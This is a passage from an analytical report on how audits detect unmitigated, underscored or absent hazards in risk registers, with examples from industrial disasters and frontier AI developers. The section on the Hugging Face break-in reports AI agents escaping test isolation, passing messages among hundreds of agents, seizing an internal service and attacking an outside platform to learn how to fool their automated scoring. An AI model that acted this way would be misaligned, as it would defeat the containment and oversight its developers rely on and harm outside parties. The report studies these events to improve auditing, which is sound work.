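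The near-zero result for new kinds of risk is more reliable than the ranking because it does not depend on how anyone weights the criteria. It also matters most for hazards absent from a risk register, because a company can assess its three or four categories very well and still have no routine for noticing that it needs another.

The reasons for leaving a risk out are nearly as useful to an auditor as the list itself, as the ruled-out failure modes at Oroville showed. Cohere explicitly excluded the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considered the research immature. That reasoning is disputable, but an auditor can find it and check whether it still holds. OpenAI and Meta published the tests a risk must pass to be listed, but did not explain which test the excluded risks had failed. One test is that the risk be measurable, so a serious danger that nobody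 yet knows how to measure could be left off. Britain at least records such dangers in a list of "risks under review".

The results describe the frameworks of 2025, and at least two leading companies have changed theirs since. The evaluators scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's main policy, from May 2025. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that December and version 3 of the main policy in February 2026. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 added harmful manipulation, but it still gives no likelihood scores or method for finding new categories. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

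A revision can also remove information. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. The final version, from August 2025, omitted them, so someone who read only that version would not know they had existed. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

### What an internal register might contain

Since outsiders rarely see a developer's real register, the best available illustration is an invented one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, use these five entries to show how auditors might decide what to examine:

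| Risk | Rating | Trend | Last assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use a model's hacking ability for a catastrophic cyberattack | 15 | Rising | Late 2025 |
| A state steals a model and uses it without restrictions | 15 | Steady | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Someone inside the company misuses an unreleased model | 8 | Steady | No date |
| A test fails to detect a dangerous ability | 10 | Rising | No date |
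| A model helps someone to develop weapons of mass destruction | 15 | Rising | No date |

The last column is the most useful addition to what the public frameworks contain. An auditor would probably start with the final entry, because it has the joint highest rating, a rising trend and no date of assessment. The single rating is less helpful because, if it multiplies two scales from 1 to 5, as the warehouse's does, a 15 could mean either a possible catastrophe or an almost certain moderate harm. The example also has no owners, actions or due dates. Auditors could choose what to examine without these, but could not tell whether anyone had reduced the risk.

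In the five sample entries, a test can fail only by missing something. None covers a model that does damage while the company is testing it. Five examples cannot cover everything, but an accident of that kind happened seven months later.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register also record its scope, its assumptions, the methods used to identify the risks, and a version history. Any of these could have exposed a failure described earlier. A statement of scope would have shown that BP's register for Macondo covered only time and cost. A list of assumptions would have included Boeing's belief that pilots would respond within seconds. A version history would have shown when the risk to installers disappeared from Australia's insulation register.

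### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover the largest developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | The underlying duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |
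| Identifying risks | Assess four named risks and look for others through a structured process | Explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | Similar to California's |
| Recording them | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model, with estimates of likelihood and severity | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
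| Outside review | Have independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Disclose any use of outside assessors; no compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a scored register, although it accepts ratings in words as well as numbers. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code's eighth commitment also requires companies to make someone responsible for checking whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. Companies can assign this check to their own staff.

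None of these rules requires a developer to publish its internal register. Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a breach. A company that writes "we may obtain input from external experts", as OpenAI does, commits itself to very little. Fines for broken promises can therefore encourage companies to make vague ones, unless the regulator also requires detail.

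Under its reading of its duties, OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the EU report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model's abilities have not materially changed. The second exception is a problem for an auditor because a model can become more dangerous when the company gives it new tools or runs more copies of it. OpenAI lists a material increase in risk from such changes as a separate reason for an update, but this depends on someone noticing the increase.

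### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models were supposed to stay in isolated environments, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 attributes most of the activity to an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

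In that report, OpenAI dates the main warnings and its response:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission and leave one another messages. An internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cyber evaluation in which agents are exchanging messages and probing the network. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
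| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared software service. They take it offline and begin repairs |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, to investigate with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of their tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scoring. They seem to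 have attacked mainly to learn how that scoring worked.

METR's findings are strong evidence of what the agents did and why, but they contain little about what OpenAI had written down beforehand. The investigators spent six days at the company and concentrated on 7–13 July. Their scope excluded the incidents during training in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The investigators also acknowledged that their wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected their judgement calls on editing and redaction.

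### Which failure type fits

The framework of 28 May was recent enough to serve as the register, and it left more than a month to act. Its definition of loss of control includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer", and its security measures include isolated environments with restricted access to the outside. The break-in was much milder than the catastrophes the framework is meant to address, but the same precautions would guard against both. The risk of a model escaping its test environment was therefore not absent from the register, on the test of precautions.

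Two details weaken that conclusion. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, so a prototype under test was arguably outside its scope. The tiers also describe the abilities of a single model and give no reason to check whether hundreds of agents could communicate through a shared service, so that hazard was absent from the public framework.

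"Underscored" is the label that best fits the public record of the escape itself. OpenAI has published no score, but its decisions imply a low one. Staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, and the company resumed such tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point about the message board or grasp its significance. As with the untested gas alarms and fans discussed earlier, a company has underscored a hazard if it trusts a control more than the evidence justifies.

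The evidence had changed quickly. If OpenAI had believed in early May that agents would defeat its isolation measures once in ten years, that estimate would have implied about a 1 in 17,000 chance of two such failures in the 40 days before 5 July. The ten-year figure is invented and the two failures may have had a common cause, but no plausible correction would make the original estimate believable. But different people may have known about different failures. If the on-call staff in June had not heard what happened in May, their decision was more reasonable than the company's overall record suggests.

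OpenAI's defence is that the attack required a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The agents also used previously unknown flaws. This is a fair excuse for not predicting the attack on Hugging Face in particular, but a weaker one for missing the general danger, because agents had already reached the internet and exchanged messages in May. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

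The case for "unmitigated" depends on whether OpenAI's rules required more than the company did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, concludes that a "High" rating for hacking ability probably requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour when the company uses the model internally at scale. METR reports that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If the models had that rating and OpenAI counted such tests as internal use, the company had already judged the hazard serious enough to require action.

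OpenAI also had a control that might have worked. After the incident, it ran the automated review system from its commercial products on records of the attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company had good reason not to block hacking during a test of it, but a system that only alerted staff would not have spoiled the test.

System cards are little help in choosing between the labels. OpenAI publishes them when it launches a model, so a prototype it never meant to release would not normally have one. A card for GPT-5.6 Sol could show how capable that model was, but the dispute is mainly about whether the test environment could contain it.

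### Was the attack foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's framework gives the state some support, because it defines the risks it covers as "foreseeable and material" and includes a model that evades its developer's controls among them. But a company can foresee a category of accident without foreseeing a particular one, just as every drilling company foresees blowouts. The alerts of June and July are better evidence for the state because they came days before the attack and concerned the same kind of test.

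Even so, their weight depends on how many similar alerts OpenAI receives. If its staff investigate hundreds a month and almost all are harmless, letting one run continue was an ordinary decision that turned out badly. If alerts about agents taking over internal systems are rare, the decision is much harder to defend. The number of alerts is one of several facts that an investigator could get only from inside the company:

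| Internal record | What an investigator would look for |
|---|---|
| The risk register as it stood on 7 July | An entry for agents escaping a test, and its score |
| The file on the 27 June alert | The severity that staff assigned, and whether they knew about the events in May |
| The incident response plan | Whether an event of that severity required staff to stop the run |
| The decision to resume tests on 7 July | Who approved it, and whether anyone had tried to break out of the repaired environment |
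| Any summaries of internal risks sent to California | What the company had told the state before the attack |

The label would change to "unmitigated" if the register gave the risk a high score and staff should have stopped the run under the developer's rules. It would change to "absent" if the register had no entry for escapes during testing, whatever was in the public framework. If the score was fair and somebody had tested the repairs properly, the attack would fall outside all three types.

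OpenAI's later actions show which precautions were feasible, but they cannot settle the question, because a company may reasonably do more after an accident than it had reason to do before. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and on 18 August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, according to *OpenAI*'s statement that day. It also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. That is a substantial amount, so if someone had proposed the same monitoring before July and been refused, the written reason for the refusal would be valuable evidence.

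## Which failure type an audit can detect

The criterion for an audit comes from a different source for each of the three failure types, which is a reason to expect that audits will detect some types more easily than others. The argument has five premises:

1. To find a failure, an auditor needs something to compare the record with.
2. For an unmitigated hazard, the criterion is already in the register. If the entry requires racks by 30 June, the auditor has to find out whether the chlorine tablets are on racks.
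3. For an underscored hazard, the register contains a score but not the correct one, so the auditor needs an independent estimate of likelihood and severity.
4. For an absent hazard, the register contains nothing to check, so the auditor needs a list of hazards that somebody made without it.
5. Checking an action usually takes less work and expertise than making an estimate, which in turn takes less than making a list.

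If the premises hold, unmitigated risks are the easiest to detect, underscored risks are harder, and absent risks are the hardest. The first four premises follow almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on the fifth, which says only what is "usually" true. The order can reverse. For example, proving that a safeguard works on ten thousand computers can take months, while anyone can see in a minute that a warehouse's risk register has no entry for fire.

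An auditor can also finish checking all 15 open actions in a register, but after thinking of 15 missing hazards has no way of knowing whether there are more.

### Tracing an action to physical proof

To look for unmitigated hazards, an auditor starts with the entries that scored above the action threshold. These should include closed entries and those that a manager has formally accepted, since either can conceal work that nobody did. For each one, the auditor looks for:

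- the name of the person who approved the action, and that person's spending limit
- the due date in earlier versions of the register
- the invoice, work order or software change
- the finished control, in the place where the hazard would arise
- the result of a test under realistic conditions

An auditor who stops after the third item can be misled by records that show a risk as closed when the fix is not in place. For example, the warehouse could produce an invoice for racks it has not yet installed. Premise 2 therefore holds only if the auditor is allowed to go and check that the work was done.

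An auditor can sometimes detect a failure just by requesting a document. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry exposed the missing national SARS plan by asking for it, and an auditor could have done the same in any year after 2008.

Auditors have to sample large registers. Suppose an organisation has closed 60 entries in its register, six of them without doing the work. An auditor who inspects 10 at random has a 32% chance of missing all six. Inspecting 20 reduces that chance to 8%. It is better to inspect every entry for a risk that could kill someone and sample the rest.

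The AI developer Anthropic has disclosed a failure that this procedure could have caught. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with automated filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on exchanges with its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports 133 million such exchanges. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised a past rating because of it.

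Someone who read only the safeguards documents would have found a serious hazard, a suitable control and the date it went live. An auditor could have found the gap by taking a harmless test request that the filters were supposed to block and sending it through every route by which people reach the models. This test requires little expertise in biology or machine learning, but it does require a complete list of routes. If the contractors' route was missing from the list, the auditor would have missed it too. The plant at Port Neches had the same problem with its list of dead legs.

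AI developers have had little auditing of this kind. Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that outside assessors mostly tested specific model abilities and safeguards, and found little evidence that anyone checked company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. If the five premises are right, assessors were giving the least attention to the failures that should be easiest to detect.

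### Rescoring from the evidence

The auditor can test a score by having specialists rate the hazard from the original evidence, as in the earlier test for disputed ratings. The specialists should not see the organisation's score, because people who have seen a number tend to stay close to it. The auditor then asks the organisation to explain any large difference between the ratings, and checks for untested assumptions and later design changes like those behind Boeing's rating of MCAS.

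The specialists can show that an entry requires action without agreeing on its true score. In the flood example, the manager rated the likelihood 1 and the severity 5, for a score of 5 against an action threshold of 8. Suppose the specialists disagree about the yearly chance of a flood and give a range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. On the company's scale, that is a likelihood of 2 or 3, which gives a score of 10 or 15. Both scores are above the threshold, so the auditor can report that the entry requires action. Rescoring is much less useful when the range crosses the threshold, because the auditor can then show only that the original score was too confident.

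An auditor's main obstacle is often lack of access. Stelling and colleagues evaluated the frameworks of twelve developers. None of these developers had published likelihood or severity scores, so an outsider had no scores to check. Even with a score, an auditor would need the evidence behind it, such as OpenAI's internal records of its agents' escapes in May and June 2026.

### Listing the hazards afresh

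Auditors look for absent hazards by writing their own list before they open the register. To build the list, they can interview staff, walk through the site, and read about accidents and near misses at similar organisations. Then they compare the two lists, treating entries as the same if they require the same precautions.

The order of work matters because an auditor who starts by reading a well-organised register of 40 hazards will mostly think of variations on those 40. In its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "threat modeling is sufficient" (Claim 7). A reviewer can judge whether the argument for that claim is coherent by reading it, but an independent list of hazards, made before reading the report, is a better test of whether the claim is true.

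If two teams make lists separately, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it was equally good at finding every other hazard, its 30 are also half of the total, so there are about 60 hazards:

(40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, which leaves about 10 that neither found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

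The register itself can serve as one of the two "teams". Suppose it has 40 entries and the auditors list 30 hazards, ten of which are not in the register. Those ten are the immediate result. The estimate that both lists missed another ten is useful mainly as a warning against ending the search there.

The method assumes that finding a hazard is equally difficult whichever one it is, and that one team's success reveals nothing about the other's. Neither is realistic, because some hazards are obvious to everyone. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, of which 40 are obvious and 60 obscure. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, the results are:

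| Hazards | Actual number | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 32 | 26 |
| Obscure | 60 | 6 | Fewer than 1 |
| All | 100 | 38 | 26 |

The formula gives 38 × 38 ÷ 26, or about 56 hazards in total. The teams found 50 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed six, when they had missed another 50. Nearly all the overlap comes from the obvious hazards, which makes both teams look thorough.

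A complete blind spot is worse, because hazards that nobody on either team has the background to recognise change neither the lists nor the overlap. Adding 30 such hazards to the first example would leave the estimate at 60, although the true total would be 90 and the teams would have missed 40.

Other errors push the estimate up. A team of chemists and a team of electricians will share few entries because they look for different things. Careless matching that misses shared hazards has the same effect. With 15 shared hazards instead of 20, the estimate of those missed by both teams rises from 10 to 25, and with 25 shared it falls to 3, so a few decisions about whether two entries describe the same hazard can change the result eightfold. For teams with similar training, the estimate is probably best read as a minimum.

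Shared blind spots are a particular concern in AI, where auditors and developers often have the same training and may have worked at the same companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles. This should reduce conflicts of interest, but it does less about shared assumptions, since someone who waits a year before auditing a former employer still has the same idea of what a dangerous model looks like. Adding people who have investigated fraud or chemical accidents to audit teams would probably help more.

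### What two earlier safety reviews missed

On 25 September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. It cut off most of the gas supply to the state of Victoria for about two weeks. Pumps that circulated warm oil had stopped, and a heat exchanger had become so cold that its steel was brittle. When operators restarted the flow of warm oil, the exchanger cracked and released gas, which ignited.

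Esso had planned a hazard and operability study of that part of the site but never did it. In such a study, a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, temperature or pressure were too high or too low, for example if the warm oil stopped flowing. About six months before the explosion, a team from Esso's parent company, Exxon, had audited the site's safety management system and reached favourable conclusions, without reporting that the study was missing.

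The auditors could have asked for the hazard study, found that it did not exist and reported that gap without knowing anything about brittle steel. They did not need to discover the danger of the cold exchanger, which the five premises imply should have been hard to find because it was absent from the register. An unfinished hazard study is itself an unmitigated action, so auditors can look for it in the same way as for the missing racks. This is often the easiest way to detect that hazards may be absent, although it doesn't show what they are.

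Longford supports the theory about what audits can detect, but experienced auditors from the same group of companies still missed a failure of the kind that is easiest to detect. One explanation is the criterion they chose. A management system can pass an audit of whether it works as designed even though a particular study has not been done, just as the warehouse could pass an audit of its quarterly meetings.

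The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates Oroville Dam, requires independent consultants to review the dam's safety every five years. After the 2017 emergency, FERC appointed a panel to examine why these reviews had not prevented it. *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) concluded that eight reviews in nearly 45 years had failed to address significant safety issues.

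The consultants had treated parts of the work as an update of the previous report. The reviews described the rock under the spillway chute as competent or excellent, although a geological map from the dam's construction showed otherwise. Hendron and colleagues infer that at least some of the consultants never read the original geology reports. In this report's terms, the consultants checked the score against earlier scores instead of estimating the risk independently. The 2014 failure mode analysis contained much the same mistake.

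A long record of reviews is also less reassuring if the reviews repeat each other. If each of eight reviews had an independent 30% chance of finding the weak rock, the chance that all eight would miss it would be 0.7^8, or about 6%. If each later review only repeated the one before, the chance of missing it would stay close to 70%, because only the first reviewer would have looked for it.

The files contained other signs. In 1969, during the first large release, operators saw far more water than expected coming out of the drains under the chute. Tests showed that the drain flow increased with the flow above, which meant water was getting through cracks in the concrete. Nobody tracked the drain flows systematically afterwards, although the panel admits that it would have been difficult to connect them to a coming failure. The owner treated repeated repairs to the cracks as maintenance, so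 they did not get the critical review that other repairs did. Each review covered the entire Oroville complex in one huge report, which in the panel's view made it easy to omit important details.

Longford and Oroville are a weak test of the order, because we know about these failures only because disasters followed. They do show that the auditor's procedure matters as much as the type of failure, since in each case the document that would have revealed the problem was either conspicuously missing or already in the owner's files.

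### How much access an AI auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Higher levels require more access and leave fewer of the company's statements unchecked:

| Level | Position in January 2026 | Access and scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all leading developers | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system |
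| 2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of company-level risks |
| 3 | Not yet feasible | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company's systems, processes and risks |
| 4 | Not yet feasible | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company |

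The proposed access includes the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Companies could protect secrets by showing some material only on site and only to part of the audit team, or by using AI to summarise documents too sensitive to share.

Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four kinds, which match the audit procedures fairly well. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, shows who should own each entry. Procedural information, such as internal reports and control designs, shows what the company meant to do. To trace an action to its end, auditors also need operational information, such as incident records and interviews, and technical information, such as logs and code. Rescoring also requires operational and technical information, along with people who can interpret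 it.

Access matters less for detecting hazards that are absent from the register. An auditor at level 4 could establish that a company was hiding nothing and still miss a danger that nobody there had considered. Interviews and incident records can suggest some missing entries, but the auditor needs outside knowledge to find the rest. The failure types therefore rank differently by difficulty of detection than by the access they require. Detecting an unmitigated hazard, for example, may require the most intrusive access but the least judgement.

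Audit results also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about governance to last longest and conclusions about a model's behaviour to decay fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, in OpenAI's July 2026 tests, agents broke into Hugging Face within a week of the company resuming testing in a repaired environment, so an audit of the old environment would have been of little use by then.

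### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has tested one of Anthropic's risk ratings with unusually good access. The rating covered a risk that AI developers take seriously, which is that AI might accelerate AI research so much that new models arrive faster than anyone can make them safe.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the acceleration of progress by automation. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company reaches it when it observes or expects two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in a single year. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. In its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period to 15 July, Anthropic put the acceleration below that threshold.

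METR could compare the public report with a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the difference:

| Document | Acceleration compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report | Best estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
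| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |

The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. METR considers it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by then, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

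The comparison needed only the private report and some arithmetic, but an independent estimate took much more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. That is about 27 weeks of one person's work for a single entry. METR took no payment from Anthropic. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores included those of unreleased models, although METR did not ask to try these models itself. Anthropic could decline individual requests, so METR depended on the company's cooperation.

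To measure progress up to October, METR's main analysis used an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After considering other evidence, most of the team estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

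Rescoring is difficult here because the plausible range spans the threshold. Experts with good access worked for half a year and showed that Anthropic's public wording was too reassuring, but they could not establish whether the company had crossed its threshold in July. "Underscored" would therefore be too strong a label for the August rating. Specialists also disagree about what follows from the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence.

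On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had described its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as not meeting the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the research. For the same reason, the prospectus does not prove that the August report was wrong about July.

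Anthropic warned in an earlier version of the prospectus, dated 26 October, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. An auditor who relied on the company's own measurements would also have been late, because benchmark results reflect research that is already complete.

Readers outside the company cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions include forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a real drawback of publishing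 them if the worry is about speed. METR could disclose that a redaction mattered but not what it contained, and it acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". An audit like this can correct a rating for people who see the evidence, but it gives everyone else only a better informed opinion to consider alongside others.

METR has also done a review with much less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the stated evidence, but could not check that evidence against the underlying data.

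### Where the order breaks down

The METR reviews also contain evidence against the order of difficulty. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, argued that there was little danger from AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accepts the rating but calls the evidence for it inadequate, partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic used. METR also noticed that the argument omitted the scenario in which AI accelerates research substantially before it can automate all of it. The reviewers could spot this absent hazard in the argument itself, whereas they later needed eleven weeks to decide how fast research was accelerating.

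Omissions can be even easier to find if the risk is well known. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that cyberattacks were not among the main threats in Anthropic's public August report. OpenAI's framework has a category for them, so anyone could have found the difference by comparing the two documents. Anthropic may assess cyberattacks in other documents, but the omission is a good reason to ask. The omission of safety from BP's risk register for the Macondo well was just as easy to see.

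The fourth premise therefore needs a correction. An auditor needs a list of hazards compiled independently of the register, but for many hazards such lists already exist in competitors' frameworks, regulations and accident reports. An auditor can compare these with the register in hours. The hazards that are hard to find are those on nobody's list. Most of the absent hazards described earlier were known to someone, so a checklist might have caught more of them than the original argument implies. For example, any Australian electrician's list of hazards for work in a roof would have included electrocution.

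An organisation that knows which checklist the auditor will use, however, can add every item on it to its register, with an owner and a date, and then stop looking for other risks. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and want to protect audit criteria from gaming. A register that copies a standard list would do well in the comparison even if it left out every danger specific to the organisation, such as two filling points with identical couplings.

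The order can also change if the organisation is dishonest, because unmitigated hazards become harder to detect. A manager who never bought the racks can forge an invoice or borrow racks for the day of the inspection. Ordinary tracing is meant to catch lapses by careless or busy people, and an auditor who suspects deception needs surprise visits and records from third parties, such as the supplier. In AI this is roughly the difference between the first two assurance levels and the fourth, which nobody can yet provide. An underscored hazard may then be easier to detect than an unmitigated one, because an estimate based on public evidence, such as a flood map, does not depend on the organisation's honesty.

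The hardest problem to fix is that an auditor may detect a failure and nothing may change. At Oroville, the consultants who did the 2014 review pointed out that nobody could produce the original calculations showing that the spillway structures were stable. The dam's owner proposed updating its earthquake studies first, and FERC agreed to the delay. The calculations were still missing more than two years later, in February 2017, when managers had to decide whether to let the lake rise over the emergency weir.

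AI auditors have even less power to insist. Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do once it meets the threshold for accelerated research, including recording all critical development work and using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models. The policy separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An auditor can later check whether the company carried out its plans, but has no criterion for the stricter measures because nobody has promised to follow them.

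Detection still makes inaction easier to see. Once a hazard that was absent or underscored is in the register with a correct score, an owner and a date, any failure to act on it leaves it unmitigated, and the next auditor can discover that by checking whether anyone did the work. This requires a next auditor who reads the previous findings and follows them up, which the eight reviews at Oroville show can't be assumed.

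| Failure type | Audit procedure | Access needed | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | Trace each required action to a finished control and test it | The register with its earlier versions, spending records, logs, and the site or system itself | Closure on paper, forged evidence, and places missing from the organisation's own lists |
| Underscored | Have specialists rescore the hazard without seeing the original score | The evidence behind the score, incident records, and staff who can explain them | Assumptions that the specialists share with the organisation, and ranges that straddle the threshold |
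| Absent, but on someone else's list | Compare the register with competitors' documents, regulations and accident reports, and confirm that required hazard studies exist | Often only the register or a public framework | Dangers peculiar to the organisation, and entries copied from a standard list |
| Absent from every available list | Have separate teams list hazards before they open the register, then compare the results | Staff interviews, the site or system, near-miss reports, and people from other fields | Anything that no team has the background to recognise |
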